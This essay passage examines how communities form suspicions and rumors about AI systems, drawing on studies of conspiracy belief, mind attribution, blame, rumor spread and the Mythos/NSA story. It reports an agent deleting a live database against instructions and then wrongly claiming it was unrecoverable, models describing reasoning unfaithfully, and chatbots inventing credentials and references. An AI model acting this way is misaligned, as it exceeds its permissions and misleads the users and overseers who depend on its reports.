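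*Experimental manipulations of control do not increase illusory pattern perception* (2018) reports seven further experiments, none of which found an effect. Two tested agent detection, the tendency to perceive that somebody or something is acting on purpose. Of the measures used, this is the closest to seeing intentions in software. The paper's reanalysis of earlier studies found a fairly small average effect and strong signs that journals had published positive results more readily than negative ones.

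Stojanov, Bering and Halberstadt (2020), in *Does Perceived Lack of Control Lead to Conspiracy Theory Beliefs?*, ran six online studies and also found no effect of reduced feelings of control on conspiracy belief. In the first study, some people wrote about a time when they had no control and others wrote about last night's dinner. The first group scored slightly lower on conspiracy thinking, though the difference could easily be chance. Yet people who generally felt less in control of their lives did believe more in conspiracies. The correlation was about −0.24, so feelings of control account for roughly 6% of the variation in conspiracy belief.

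Writing about a helpless moment is very different from depending on one app for months, so these failures don't show that long dependence has no effect. *Does Lower Psychological Need Satisfaction Foster Conspiracy Belief?* (Albath, Greifeneder and colleagues, 2024) comes closer to testing long-term effects, using four yearly surveys of 55,269 New Zealanders in all. When a person's sense of control fell, their belief in conspiracies tended to rise slightly in the next survey. Rises in conspiracy belief also preceded falls in the sense of control, so believing in a conspiracy doesn't seem to make people feel more in control.

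Even this small effect is hard to interpret. One of the two survey items about control was "Other people have too much power or control over important parts of my life", and agreeing with that already expresses suspicion of other people. It may also accurately describe the working life of a courier, or of a programmer with only one approved tool.

Research on power offers more convincing evidence that dependence matters. Mooney (2014) describes the work of Roderick Kramer, a social psychologist at Stanford, who found that graduate students spent far more time worrying about their relationships with faculty members than the faculty did. The professors were thinking about the people they answered to. Such watchfulness can lead to what Kramer calls the sinister attribution error, as when an employee takes a boss's silence for anger although the boss hasn't read the email. It can also lead people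 to see unrelated events as parts of a single plot.

An AI operator's engineers may be much like the professors. If they change a dispatch rule to shorten delivery times, they may never think about the couriers who turned down jobs that week. The couriers who lose work will look for the reason in their own recent behavior, and some will conclude that they are being punished for turning down jobs, though neither the engineers nor the software intended that.

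In *Just because you're powerless doesn't mean they aren't out to get you*, Schaerer, Foulk and colleagues (2021) report five studies with 2,341 participants. They found that having little power made people more paranoid, and that paranoia in turn made them more aggressive. Three of the studies were experiments, so a causal reading is more plausible here than for loneliness. The effect was weaker among people with other resources, such as higher socioeconomic status or a supportive organization. Couriers who could easily switch to another app might therefore be less suspicious of the one they use, although the researchers did not test this.

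Acting on suspicions about an app can be sensible even when most of them are wrong. Suppose a courier suspects that the app punishes people who refuse jobs. Acting on the suspicion by accepting every job costs 1 unit of income if it is false, while ignoring it costs 20 if it is true. If *p* is the probability that the app punishes refusals, accepting every job costs less on average when 20*p* is greater than 1 − *p*, or when *p* is above 1/21 (about 4.8%). A courier may therefore accept every job while thinking that the app probably doesn't punish anyone.

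Most of this research is about suspicion of other people, but *Anthropomorphism-based causal and responsibility attributions to robots* describes an experiment in which participants' pay depended on a repeated game with a human, a robot or a computer. When the pay was unexpectedly low, people who rated the robot as better able to plan and act were less likely to see it as the cause. Those who rated it as better able to sense and feel held it more responsible. Neither link appeared for the computer. So seeing more agency in a machine doesn't automatically lead people to blame it, and the machine's physical form may also matter.

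### What a five-minute video can change

A community that depends on an AI system can suspect the software, its operator or both. Whom or what its members suspect may depend partly on how others have described the software to them.

Chen, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, tested this with three short videos about language models. The videos had the same narrator, introduction, ending and explanation of how the models learn from data. They differed in one part, which drew on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's three ways of explaining a complicated thing. The "machine" video explained how the models generate text, the "tool" video explained which tasks they suit, and the "companion" video presented them as possible social partners with agency and intentions.

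In November 2024 the researchers assigned 470 American adults without specialist knowledge to watch one of the videos or none. Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, how far they thought language models have each of 40 mental capacities. A statistical analysis sorted the capacities into three groups.

| Average rating (1 to 7) | Companion video | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive capacities, such as remembering and reasoning | 5.00 | 4.47 |
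| "Emotional" capacities, including having intentions and free will | 2.15 | 1.62 |
| Physiological capacities | 1.14 | 1.12 |
| How human-like the models are | 2.62 | 2.15 |

The companion video raised ratings for thinking and feeling but not for bodily capacities. The effect remained when the researchers left out the five capacities the video had mentioned, so viewers had drawn conclusions of their own. But their firm disbelief weakened only slightly. Intentions and free will, the capacities closest to autonomy, belong to a group whose ratings averaged barely above 2 even among people who had just heard that a chatbot could be a companion.

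The machine and tool videos did not lower the ratings compared with no video. Ratings of emotional capacities had little room to fall, but ratings of cognitive ones had plenty. Viewers of either video did feel more confident about getting a model to do what they wanted than people who saw no video. Tool viewers also trusted the models' output more than companion viewers did (4.77 against 4.31), which is further evidence that seeing more mind in a system doesn't mean trusting it more.

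The videos portrayed the same technology in competing ways, but watching any of them made people more confident in their ratings. Their average confidence was 4.95, compared with 4.47 for people who saw no video.

In August 2025 Chen and colleagues repeated the experiment with 604 new participants and added a test of reliance. Participants answered eight hard factual questions, each with two possible answers, such as whether people can scuba dive at the sunken city of Port Royal. For each question they saw a reply from "Theta", a fictitious AI system. Half of Theta's replies were wrong, and half contradicted themselves, whether right or wrong. The researchers counted how often participants gave Theta's answer.

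The companion video again raised the mental ratings, but the choice of video made almost no difference to overall reliance. People agreed with Theta 76.6% of the time after the companion video, 75.1% after the machine video, 74.4% after the tool video and 75.8% after no video. Contradictions mattered much more, with agreement at 85% when a reply was consistent and 62% when it contradicted itself. Among people who had watched the machine video, agreement with self-contradictory replies was 57%.

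Thinking of the system as a machine may therefore have made people a little more alert to contradictions, but people who notice contradictions don't necessarily notice errors. Participants agreed with Theta somewhat more often when it was wrong than when it was right, although the difference was not statistically reliable. The questions were low-stakes, and few real systems contradict themselves in half of their answers, so the experiment can't show how the way an agent is described affects someone who uses it at work every day.

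Experience with Theta seems to have counteracted some of the messages. Companion viewers who had already worked through the questions rated the models' cognitive capacities at 5.41, compared with 5.83 for those who had not, and the tool group showed a similar drop. But the effect was not significant across all groups combined. Ratings of cognitive capacities were also lower in August 2025 than nine months earlier (5.22 against 5.58), although the models had improved. The two samples contained different people, chosen in slightly different ways, but the result is a reason not to assume that people will credit AI systems with more as the systems become more capable.

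### How a true statement becomes a false theory

People who deny that an AI system can act by itself often start from something true, such as "it only predicts the next word." This is a reasonable summary of how a language model generates text, but people mistakenly use it to decide what a whole product can do.

*Six misconceptions about large language models* describes how a phrase coined to make a limited point becomes a general account of what the systems are, as others repeat it without the limits. "Stochastic parrots" began as shorthand for a broad critique of the scale of language models, the origins of their data and the harms of human-like text. "A blurry JPEG" of the web was a comparison with data compression. Each phrase identifies a real feature of the models but misleads when people treat that feature as a full description.

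| Belief | What is true in it | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| It is just autocomplete | Training teaches the model to predict the next token, a word or part of one | The finished product may use tools and act on the results |
| It gives the average of the internet | The model learns from an enormous body of text | Prompts and settings affect which of many possible replies appears |
| It copies its training data | Models sometimes reproduce passages | Most output recombines patterns from many sources |
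| It remembers everything about me, or nothing | The model itself stays fixed during use | The product may keep notes, logs and profiles outside the model |
| Its safety training is a filter over a neutral core | Some products do have separate filters | Training changes the same model that holds the knowledge and skills |
| It thinks like a human, or understands nothing | It does many tasks well without a human-like mind | Competence at a task and agency are different questions |

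A coding agent can select a file and delete it without anyone approving that step, even though its model only predicts words. The model receives a request and some file listings and predicts the text that should follow, which may be a command. Other software runs the command and puts the result into the model's next input, and the model predicts again. The fact that the model predicts words therefore doesn't rule out that the agent decided to delete the file.

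Tools can change what a system can do without any change to the model. *Six misconceptions* gives the example of GeneGPT, which lets a language model query genetics databases. It scored 0.83 on a genomics test, while models without such tools scored between 0.00 and 0.44. Someone who knew only that the model predicts words could not have foreseen the difference.

Many survey respondents accepted the statement "It only does what people tell it to do". The statement is mistaken in a similar way, because the person who set an agent's goal may not have chosen its steps.

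Other people make the opposite error, also starting from true observations. A chatbot may write fluently, solve hard problems and refer to itself as "I", and they infer that it has stable desires and plans. According to *Six misconceptions*, both camps confuse competence with agency. Those who see intentions treat good performance as proof of a mind, while those who deny them conclude that the performance is trivial because the system lacks a human-like mind.

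The paper firmly states that current systems have no unified beliefs or intentions and no consciousness. Some philosophers and researchers would dispute parts of that. A community trying to find out who or what deleted a file does not need to settle the dispute, because the answer depends on the commands, the permissions and the loop that connects them.

A true description of what an AI system did can also hide who controls it. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model whose weights anyone can download, refuses to answer some political questions or gives the official line on them. Some of this behavior comes from training, but in the company's own app, separate filters also interrupt or overwrite replies. If one user says "the model refused" and another says "the company blocked it" about the same blank answer, both may be partly right.

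### Whom people blame

Users who disagree about what kind of thing a chatbot is will probably also disagree about who is to blame for its behavior. For *The Siren Song of LLMs*, Shi, Xiao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 34 people, most of them young, about 11 invented conversations based on real incidents. Each conversation had a neutral reply and a manipulative one, which might flatter the user, push a product or pry into private matters. Participants then said who was responsible for any manipulation they saw.

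When a chatbot posed as a licensed counselor, 22 participants blamed the company, eight blamed the model, two blamed the user and two blamed nobody. When a chatbot supplied academic references that looked invented, 13 blamed the model, 11 the company and two the user. When a chatbot gave excessive praise, six blamed the user, one of whom reasoned that users "just blindly trust" the chatbot.

The counselor's made-up license number and the made-up references are much the same kind of thing, plausible text that refers to nothing real. People may have blamed the company for the first because posing as a counselor looks like a design decision, and the model for the second because false references look like a malfunction. Shi and colleagues report that participants who saw a behavior as deceptive often attributed it to deliberate design. If so, people judge who directed an action by how purposeful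 it looks, which is unreliable because a model can produce purposeful-looking text that nobody planned.

These numbers come from a small group, and the interviewers' questions suggested the model as a possible culprit, so some people may have named it only because they were prompted. Earlier research on manipulative websites found that users overwhelmingly blamed the company. With chatbots, users seem to spread the blame more widely, and one participant thought that disclaimers put the company in "a grey area".

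Companies can benefit from that uncertainty. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, which *Six misconceptions* discusses, a tribunal held the airline liable for false information from its chatbot and rejected the suggestion that the chatbot could be separately responsible. Over-attribution would have helped the airline in that case. In other disputes, a company may prefer under-attribution and insist, for instance, that its agent only followed the customer's instructions.

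### Why a system's account of itself is weak evidence

People who can't decide whether to blame the model or the company may ask the model. One of Shi and colleagues' participants had tried something similar with a doubtful reference, and said the chatbot "will name a wrong one" when asked which article it meant.

In August 2025 the social network X briefly suspended the account of Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, which also owns X. When users later asked Grok what had happened, its replies gave various reasons, including a technical error and its accusation that Israel and the United States were committing genocide in Gaza. Musk called the suspension "a dumb error" and said that Grok did not know the reason for it. Outsiders could not check his explanation either, but his point about Grok's knowledge was sound. A language model has no information about a platform's moderation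 decisions unless someone includes it in the model's input. Without that information, a question about why something happened can still prompt the model to produce an explanation.

The distinctions in *Six misconceptions* suggest judging such statements by where the information could have come from. A model can draw on patterns learned in training, the text it is currently processing, and any outside records the product supplies. If that text still includes the session's commands, a coding agent may report quite accurately which file it deleted. But the text contains no record of the computation that led to the choice, so the reason the agent gives for the deletion is much less certain.

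Training also shapes what chatbots say about themselves. A chatbot that a company has trained to say it has no goals of its own will probably say so whether or not it is true. Likewise, a chatbot playing a character who longs for freedom will probably say it wants to be free even if it doesn't. Neither claim should change anyone's mind about whether the chatbot has goals.

Experiments show that a model's explanation of how it reached an answer can be very different from the process it used. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced how the model Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One pathway estimated the size of the sum while another worked out the last digit. When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it described adding the ones and carrying the 1, the method that schools teach.

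A model's written reasoning can also omit something that influenced its answer. For another Anthropic paper from 2025, *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, researchers added hints to test questions. When the models used a hint, it appeared in the written reasoning about 25% of the time for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and about 39% for DeepSeek-R1. A reader relying on that reasoning would usually have missed the hint's influence.

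However, models' self-reports sometimes reflect what is happening inside them. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, also from 2025, Lindsey inserted the internal pattern for a particular concept into a model's activity and asked whether it noticed anything unusual. Claude Opus 4.1 detected and named the concept in about 20% of trials under the best conditions, and it rarely reported one when nothing was there. That is far better than chance, but self-reports that miss about four out of five insertions can't settle a dispute about what happened inside a model. Newer models have since replaced all of those in these experiments, and their self-reports may be more accurate or less accurate.

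People can often check an AI system's statements about the outside world without knowing anything about the model. In July 2025, the software entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was building an app with an agent from the company Replit when the agent deleted a live database, despite instructions to change nothing. The agent wrote that it had "panicked", which sounds like a person confessing to a mistake. It also wrote that the data could not be restored. Lemkin tried the restore function anyway, and it worked.

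## How a suspicion becomes a rumor and changes on the way

Jason Lemkin could check the agent's claim because he had access to the restore function. People who later heard about the deleted database had only someone's account. Most suspicions about AI systems reach people secondhand, so what a community believes depends on which stories its members repeat and how they change them.

### Why people repeat some stories and ignore others

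Gordon Allport and Leo Postman, two American psychologists, proposed the best-known rule about rumors in *The Psychology of Rumor* (1947). They held that the amount of rumor in circulation (R) varies with the importance of the subject to the people concerned (i) times the ambiguity of the evidence about it (a):

R ∼ i × a

Allport and Postman multiplied importance by ambiguity because they thought a rumor needs both. Their example was the price of camels in Afghanistan. Most Americans don't know the price, but they don't spread rumors about it because it doesn't matter to them. By the same reasoning, people won't spread rumors about something important if the facts are plain.

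Some invented ratings out of 10 show the difference between multiplying importance by ambiguity and adding them. Suppose couriers rate the way a dispatch app assigns jobs 9 for importance and 8 for ambiguity, a product of 72. Customers find it equally ambiguous but hardly care, so their product is 1 × 8 = 8. Adding the ratings would give 17 and 9, which would suggest that customers gossip about dispatch rules roughly half as much as couriers do. If the operator made the rules completely clear, the couriers' product would drop to zero, but their sum would still be 9.

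Nobody has a scale for doing this arithmetic with real rumors, and Allport and Postman had little direct evidence for their rule. It is safer to read the rule as a claim that both conditions are necessary. Even that is probably too strong, since people spread rumors about celebrities who have no effect on their lives.

Later researchers added the listener's emotional state as a factor. Ralph Rosnow, who reviewed the evidence in *American Psychologist* in 1991, kept uncertainty and personal stakes but also gave anxiety a large role. In a 1973 experiment, Susan Anthony had planted a rumor in groups of high school students and found that it spread further in the anxious groups. Anxiety differs from importance, because two couriers can depend equally on an app while only one of them worries about it.

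Rosnow also added credibility. He and his colleagues had collected rumors during a faculty strike at an American university, and found that people were more likely to pass on the ones they believed. DiFonzo and Bordia also include belief and anxiety, along with a feeling that one lacks control. They point out that people have social reasons for repeating a story. A courier may warn a friend about the app mainly to be a good friend, without thinking much about whether the warning is true.

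### What retelling does to a story

Allport and Postman also studied how stories change. They showed one person a picture, had that person describe it to a second who couldn't see it, and had the second tell a third, through a chain of six or seven people. About 70% of the details disappeared in the first five or six retellings. They described three changes:

- *Leveling*: the story gets shorter and loses details.
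- *Sharpening*: the few details that survive become more prominent.
- *Assimilation*: people alter the story to fit what they already expect, believe or care about.

The most famous picture in Allport and Postman's *The Psychology of Rumor* showed a white man holding a razor while arguing with a Black man on a subway train. In more than half of the chains in which people passed on a description of it, someone moved the razor to the Black man's hand, replacing the original detail with one that fitted a racist stereotype.

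A story about a coding agent could change in the same way. "The agent deleted an old configuration file under a permission I gave it three weeks ago" could lose the permission and the date and become "the agent deleted our files". Someone who already expects AI to escape human control may then add that the agent disobeyed orders, while someone who thinks software never does anything by itself may add that an employee was responsible. Assimilation can therefore lead people to attribute either too much or too little autonomy to the agent.

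The sociologist Tamotsu Shibutani had a much more favorable view of rumor. During World War II he lived in the camps where the US government confined Japanese Americans, who badly needed news and got little. In *Improvised News* (1966), he described rumor as something people do together when official news doesn't tell them what they need to know. One person brings a report, another interprets it, a third doubts it, and the group works toward an explanation it can act on. In his account, a false rumor is more like a failed hypothesis than a message garbled in retelling.

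Bordia and DiFonzo found some support for this in 2004, when they analyzed 14 online discussions of rumors. The most common kind of statement was an attempt to make sense of the situation. People also asked questions, gave evidence and expressed doubt.

The two views conflict less than they seem to, because they describe different conditions. Allport and Postman's participants could not question the person before them or discuss the story with anyone else, so they could not cooperate in the way that interested Shibutani. But discussion doesn't correct a rumor if everyone in the group shares the same prejudice or lacks the same fact. On social media, some people pass a screenshot along with no more discussion than in the laboratory chains, while others at the same time argue in the comments about whether it's true.

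### How a test became a break-in

In June 2026 a claim spread that Mythos, an AI model made by the company Anthropic, had "hacked the NSA". The NSA, the US National Security Agency, spies on foreign communications and protects the government's secret networks. Mythos was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, so Anthropic gave it only to vetted partners, through a program called Project Glasswing, to help them secure their systems.

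The best account came last, on June 23, when an anonymous US official told the Associated Press that Anthropic and US intelligence agencies had tested Mythos on highly secure government systems. The model identified certain vulnerabilities within hours, according to *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* (2026), the AP report as republished by the radio station WGAU. The official added that this did not mean the model could exploit them in that time.

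If that account is right, people set the goal and started the test, and the agencies approved it. Nobody has said publicly how many of the steps Mythos chose for itself.

The retelling began when General Joshua Rudd, who heads both the NSA and the military's Cyber Command, described the result to Mark Warner, the vice-chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee. They spoke privately, so outsiders can't tell which of them first said "broke into". The difference between finding a weakness and using it was lost somewhere between the test and Warner's public remarks. None of the four answers had changed yet, since both men presumably knew this was a test.

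Warner repeated the remark on June 11 at the Senate Banking Committee's open hearing *AI and the American Dream* (2026), saying that "this tool" had broken into "almost all of our classified systems" in hours. The four witnesses came from a trade association and three policy institutes, not the NSA, so none was in a position to explain the test. Virtual Uncle's newsletter article *The NSA Didn’t Say Mythos Hacked America* gives a longer version of Warner's words, in which he added "thank God it was Anthropic" and argued that the country could not rely on voluntary testing by less ethical companies.

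The hearing added a political purpose to the story and removed the explicit statement that the agencies had agreed to the break-in. Someone who heard the whole argument could still have worked out who approved it, because Warner was talking about testing and a tool normally has a user.

On June 14 The Economist quoted him in *Donald Trump's blocking of Anthropic is capricious and chaotic* (2026). The article covered the government's June 12 order barring all foreigners from using Mythos 5 or Fable 5, a more limited model that Anthropic had released to the public three days earlier. It quoted him accurately and named both Warner and Rudd, but it left out Warner's case for mandatory testing and put the remark in a passage about how powerful AI is. It also started the quotation one phrase later, so that "Mythos" broke in instead of "this tool". Readers now saw a named model acting, with no sign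 that a person was using it.

For about a week, few people noticed the quotation. Then, over the weekend of June 20 and 21, posts claimed that the NSA had confirmed a breach. Straight Arrow's *No, the NSA wasn't hacked by AI. Here's what actually happened* describes how users took the quotation out of context to make this claim. They left out the senator, the private conversation and the hearing, and added a confirmation that the NSA had never given. Virtual Uncle reports that some early posts referred to "classified test systems", a phrase Warner hadn't used, while others left out the word "test".

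The word "breach" changed the answers to two of the four questions. It implies that nobody approved the intrusion and that the agency found out only afterward. The posts did not say who had set the goal, so readers could assume it was the model itself, its maker or a foreign government.

Allport and Postman's rule explains part of this. The ban mattered to many people because Anthropic could not easily check its users' nationality and had switched off both models for everyone. The evidence was also ambiguous, and a break-in at the NSA would have explained all of it. *The Mythos/NSA Breach Claim* (The CyberSec Guru, 2026), a security blog's review of the sources, lists at least three explanations for the ban that were in circulation: a way of getting around Fable's safeguards, alarm at what Mythos had done to the classified systems, and a South Korean partner's suspected ties to China.

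But the ban was just as important and just as unexplained on June 14, when the quotation appeared and hardly anyone repeated it. A week later, the claim sounded more credible because "a senator says that a general told him" had become "the NSA confirms". That fits Rosnow's addition to the rule, although a single widely followed account, or chance, could also explain the timing.

Shashank Joshi, who wrote the article, responded on X on June 21. "It would be a mistake to read that literally, I think," he wrote. He supposed that the result depended on "using Mythos alongside other tools under very particular conditions" and said he should have added caveats. His correction, which was openly a guess, put a user back into the story, so the account of who started the action changed again. He did not say who had approved it.

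Others soon reported his guess as fact. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s powerful Mythos AI reportedly breached ‘almost all’ NSA classified systems* credited Joshi with clarifying that the breach took place in an authorized test, where Mythos was paired with other defensive tools in simulated conditions. Joshi mentioned neither authorization nor simulation in the words Straight Arrow quotes. Virtual Uncle went further and described replicas of the NSA's networks without giving a source. The CyberSec Guru was more careful, noting that the detail about a test was plausible but unconfirmed and absent from The Economist.

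On June 21, "it was only a test" was also a rumor, because nobody had verified it. Two days later, the official confirmed the test to the Associated Press, but the claim about the replicas remains unconfirmed.

Tom's Hardware also dated the test to June 11, the date of the hearing. That mistake put the test one day before the ban and made it look like the cause. On June 23, two days after Joshi's correction, Natural News' *NSA and Cyber Command Systems Breached by “Mythos” in Hours, Senator Says* (2026) also wrongly dated the breach to June 11 and attributed it to "an entity known as 'Mythos'". In less than two weeks, a tool had become a named model and then an entity. Meanwhile, the headline of Lenta.ru's *Нейросеть взломала засекреченные данные Агентства национальной безопасности США* (2026) had told Russian readers that a neural network hacked the NSA's secret data, although Warner had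 spoken of "our" classified systems, which could have belonged to any part of the government.

Even accurate reports kept some of the error. The Express Tribune's *Anthropic's Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, AP reports* (2026) included the official's distinction between finding flaws and exploiting them, but its subheading attributed to the NSA chief the claim that Mythos "broke into" the systems. People who read only the top of the page would have seen the version that the article corrected.

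Unlike the messages in the laboratory chains, the central quotation in this one changed very little, because copying and pasting preserves words exactly. Leveling affected everything around the quotation, including who was speaking, to whom, and for what purpose. A reader who searched for the quotation would have found it in The Economist and felt more certain that the NSA had been hacked.

People were also cooperating in the way Shibutani described. In one online discussion of the article, a commenter insisted that it contained no such quotation, then conceded when someone pointed to the paragraph. Another commenter pointed out that the remark had passed through a general and a senator, neither a computer expert, and guessed that the original briefing had been about a vulnerability. This guess was close to what the official told the Associated Press.

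But people also interpreted the story to fit what they already thought. Tom's Hardware sorted reactions on a forum for users of Anthropic's Claude models into three groups. The largest took the story as proof that the government was bad at security. Another suspected exaggeration or a marketing stunt, and a minority thought the skeptics were underestimating how fast AI was improving.

The correction can mislead too. Readers can know that the test was authorized without knowing how much the model did unaided once it began. Mythos may have needed a specialist's guidance at every stage, or it may have found the flaws almost alone. A reader who moves from "it hacked the NSA" to "it was just a test, so it did nothing by itself" probably overestimated the model's autonomy at first and may now underestimate it.

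Sofia Rubinson of NewsGuard, a company that rates the credibility of news sites, told Straight Arrow that corrections often don't go viral and may never reach the people who believed the original claim. Experiments on denying rumors test whether a denial works on the people it does reach.

### Why some people never hear

Even a successful rumor misses some people. In 1964 the mathematicians Daryl Daley and David Kendall published a model that explains why, without assuming that anybody is isolated or uninterested. It divides a population into people who haven't heard the rumor, spreaders who pass it on, and stiflers who know it but have stopped passing it on. People meet in pairs at random, and a meeting that involves a spreader has one of three results:

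- If the other person hasn't heard the rumor, that person becomes a spreader.
- If the other person is also a spreader, both become stiflers.
- If the other person is a stifler, the spreader becomes a stifler.

People stop spreading a rumor because they find out that others have already heard it. This is the main difference between a rumor and a disease, since people recover from flu whether or not they meet others who have had it.

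The model predicts that about 20% of people never hear the rumor. The result follows from counting meetings:

1. Every spreader stops after one meeting with somebody who already knows.
2. Everyone who hears the rumor, apart from the person who started it, hears it first from a spreader. There are as many spreaders as hearers, so each spreader informs one new person on average.
3. A spreader therefore has two meetings on average before stopping. If *h* is the share of the population that eventually hears the rumor, spreaders have 2*h* meetings for every person in the population.
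4. These meetings fall on people at random. When events fall at random with an average of 2*h* per person, the chance that a particular person gets none is e^(−2*h*), where e is about 2.718.
5. The people who get none are those who never hear, so 1 − *h* = e^(−2*h*).

Apart from *h* = 0, where the rumor never spreads, the only solution is *h* ≈ 0.797, so about 20.3% of people never hear the rumor. As a check, 2 × 0.797 is 1.594, and e^(−1.594) is 0.203.

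The number of people spreading the rumor grows while more than half the population hasn't heard it, because a spreader's next meeting is then more likely to create a new spreader than to make the current one stop. Once half the population has heard it, the number of spreaders falls. The rumor dies out with a fifth of the population still uninformed, because spreaders keep meeting one another and people who have already stopped.

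In a group of 200 couriers who talked only in pairs, about 40 would never hear the rumor that the app punishes people who decline jobs. A researcher who found some couriers declining jobs freely would be wrong to assume that they had considered the rumor and rejected it.

The 20% depends heavily on the rules about stopping. The same counting gives very different answers if they change slightly.

| Rule | Share who never hear |
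|---|---|
| Spreaders stop the first time they meet someone who knows | 20% |
| They stop the second time | 6% |
| They stop the third time | 2% |
| They stop the first time, but only half of those who hear ever pass it on | 42% |

Most of the model's assumptions fail on social media. A post can reach a million people at once, whereas the model's spreaders talk to one person at a time. Most readers never share the post, which limits how far it spreads. People also follow others like themselves rather than meeting at random, so a rumor can reach nearly everyone in a forum for programmers and almost no one outside it.

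The assumption that people stop spreading a story once it is stale also fails online. Someone who tells a friend a stale story in person sees that the friend is bored and stops, but someone who reposts it gets no such signal from readers who have seen it before, and may get likes from those who haven't. Feeds can also keep recommending a post after its author has lost interest. Stale news may even look more believable online, since a high share count can pass for confirmation.

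In the model, the rumor is also one fixed message. The Mythos story was several messages, and a person could stop spreading "the NSA confirms a breach" and start spreading "it was only a test" the same afternoon. Daley and Kendall's result is therefore a poor forecast of how many people will hear a story about an AI system. It is still useful because it shows that a rumor can stop spreading before everyone has heard it, even if no one has disproved it.

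### When rumors become more accurate

Rumors look much more accurate in research outside the laboratory than in the chains of picture descriptions. Theodore Caplow, a sociologist who served in an American regiment during the Second World War, reported in 1947 that rumors there correctly predicted nearly every major operation and move before the official announcement. They did not become less accurate as they spread. Soldiers relied on regular channels, said how much they trusted a report when they passed it on, and stopped listening to people who had been wrong.

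Studies of offices and factories have often reached similar conclusions. Keith Davis, who studied workplace grapevines for decades, estimated that well over three quarters of the information in them was accurate under normal conditions. But Robert Hershey followed 30 rumors in six companies in the 1960s and found that 16 were groundless, nine accurate and five partly true.

The disagreement probably comes partly from what researchers count. Davis's estimate covers individual details, while Hershey judged whole rumors. The claim "Mythos broke into the NSA's classified systems in hours" names the right model and is roughly right about the speed and the kind of target, so it would score quite well on a count of details. But it omits that the agencies had arranged the test, which reverses its meaning. A rumor can get most details right and still mislead people about an AI system's autonomy, because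 who approved the action may be a single detail.

The sociologist H. Taylor Buckner argued in 1965 that rumors tend to become more accurate as they spread when people know the subject, have time to think and can compare several reports, and less accurate when people lack the knowledge or desire to judge what they hear. This explains most of the difference between Caplow's soldiers and Allport and Postman's participants. The soldiers heard the same story from several people, could ask about it and knew how their regiment worked.

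Large public platforms lack most of these advantages. Soroush Vosoughi, Deb Roy and Sinan Aral examined about 126,000 stories shared on Twitter between 2006 and 2017, and found that false ones were 70% more likely than true ones to be retweeted. They included only stories that fact-checkers had taken up, which excludes most of what people say to one another. They also compared different stories, so the result doesn't show that any one story became less accurate as it spread. But it is a good reason not to expect users of these platforms to correct rumors as the regiment did.

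Another problem with applying the workplace findings to AI systems is that there may not be a document to leak. When a regiment is about to move or a company is about to dismiss people, somebody has seen the orders or the list and can leak them. Everybody then finds out whether the rumor was true, so they learn whom to trust next time. With an AI system, even the engineers may not know why an agent deleted one file and kept another, and no announcement will ever settle the question. Rumors about a hidden instruction or a planned rule change should therefore become accurate more easily than rumors about why a model did something.

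Dependent communities do have some of what Buckner thought necessary, since their members know the system's behavior well and talk about it constantly. For *Managing Visibility on YouTube through Algorithmic Gossip* (2019), Sophie Bishop studied one such community, YouTube beauty creators, whose income depends on how often the site's software recommends their videos. They can't see how it selects videos, and a creator who leaves for another site may lose most of her audience.

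Bishop used the term "algorithmic gossip" for the theories and strategies these creators shared to stay visible and keep their income steady. They discussed what the software seemed to reward, and changed what they made and how they uploaded it accordingly. She argued that people dismiss gossip too easily, partly because they associate it with women, and that these creators used it to produce knowledge the company did not provide. This is close to Shibutani's view, except that the creators' situation never became clear, because the company could change the system at any time.

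In a second study, from 2020, Bishop looked at self-styled experts who sell advice about YouTube's algorithm. Unlike ordinary creators, these experts have a financial reason to sound certain, because few customers will pay to hear that nobody knows how the algorithm works. She found that their advice also tended to steer creators toward what suited YouTube. Creators who start by pooling their own observations can end up paying experts for more confident versions of them.

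Bishop did not measure whether the gossip was correct, and she could hardly have done so without access to YouTube's software. Her evidence shows how seriously people can take a shared theory and how much work they will do because of it. Their success would not prove the theory right. If every creator in a group comes to believe that the software rewards daily uploads, they will all upload daily, and those who do well will credit the schedule. But the group can't tell whether the schedule made any difference, because nobody in it uploads less often.

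## How communities that rely on a system test their suspicions

A community can learn more than those YouTube creators did if its members have records from before a suspected change, use the system in different ways, or alter one setting and watch the result. Programmers who relied on the coding agent Claude Code did all three in March and April 2026, and the operator then published its own account of what had gone wrong.

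The language model in Anthropic's Claude Code was usually Claude Opus 4.6 at the time. Programmers call the software around the model the harness. A fault in the harness can make the agent much worse while the model stays the same, and users can't easily tell this from a change in the model.

### The complaints and the theory

Some users already distrusted Anthropic on this point. In September 2025 the company had admitted that bugs had made Claude's answers worse, but said it never lowered quality because of demand. A January 2026 discussion was about an independent tracker that had measured a drop of about 4% in Claude Code's score over a month.

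By late March many more people were complaining. They said the agent gave up halfway through tasks, ignored instructions and chose the "simplest fix" even when it was wrong. Some called this "AI shrinkflation", meaning the same price for a weaker product. Their main theory was that Anthropic had too little computing power for its new customers and had secretly made the model think less. "Thinking" is the text a model generates before it answers, and generating more of it takes more computing power.

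The theory was reasonable. According to VentureBeat, Anthropic announced on March 26 that subscribers would use up their session limits faster at peak hours "to manage growing demand". *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash* (Nolan, 2026) adds that the company had suffered outages and had announced fewer large data center deals than some rivals.

On April 2 Stella Laurenzo, a senior director in the chip maker AMD's AI group, filed a bug report with Anthropic on GitHub. It covered 6,852 session files, 17,871 blocks of thinking and 234,760 tool uses. According to *Viral BridgeBench Post Claims Claude Opus 4.6 Was 'Nerfed'* (Okoth, 2026), Laurenzo found that Anthropic's agent had gone from reading 6.6 files per edit to 2.0, and that its reasoning had become about 67% shallower by late February.

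The first of those findings is much stronger than the second. A log records each file the agent reads, so anyone with the log can count the reads. Laurenzo had to estimate the depth of reasoning because Anthropic began hiding the thinking in February. Claude wrote the report from logs of its own sessions, and may have mistaken hidden thinking for missing thinking.

The report reached Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers, on April 6. In the thread *Issue*, a commenter who claimed to have written the report said that Anthropic had made thinking vary with the load on its servers, had hidden it "so no one could notice", and had run it at about a tenth of its former depth for a month. These claims went well beyond what a user's logs could show, since the logs contain no information about the load on Anthropic's servers or its engineers' reasons for hiding anything.

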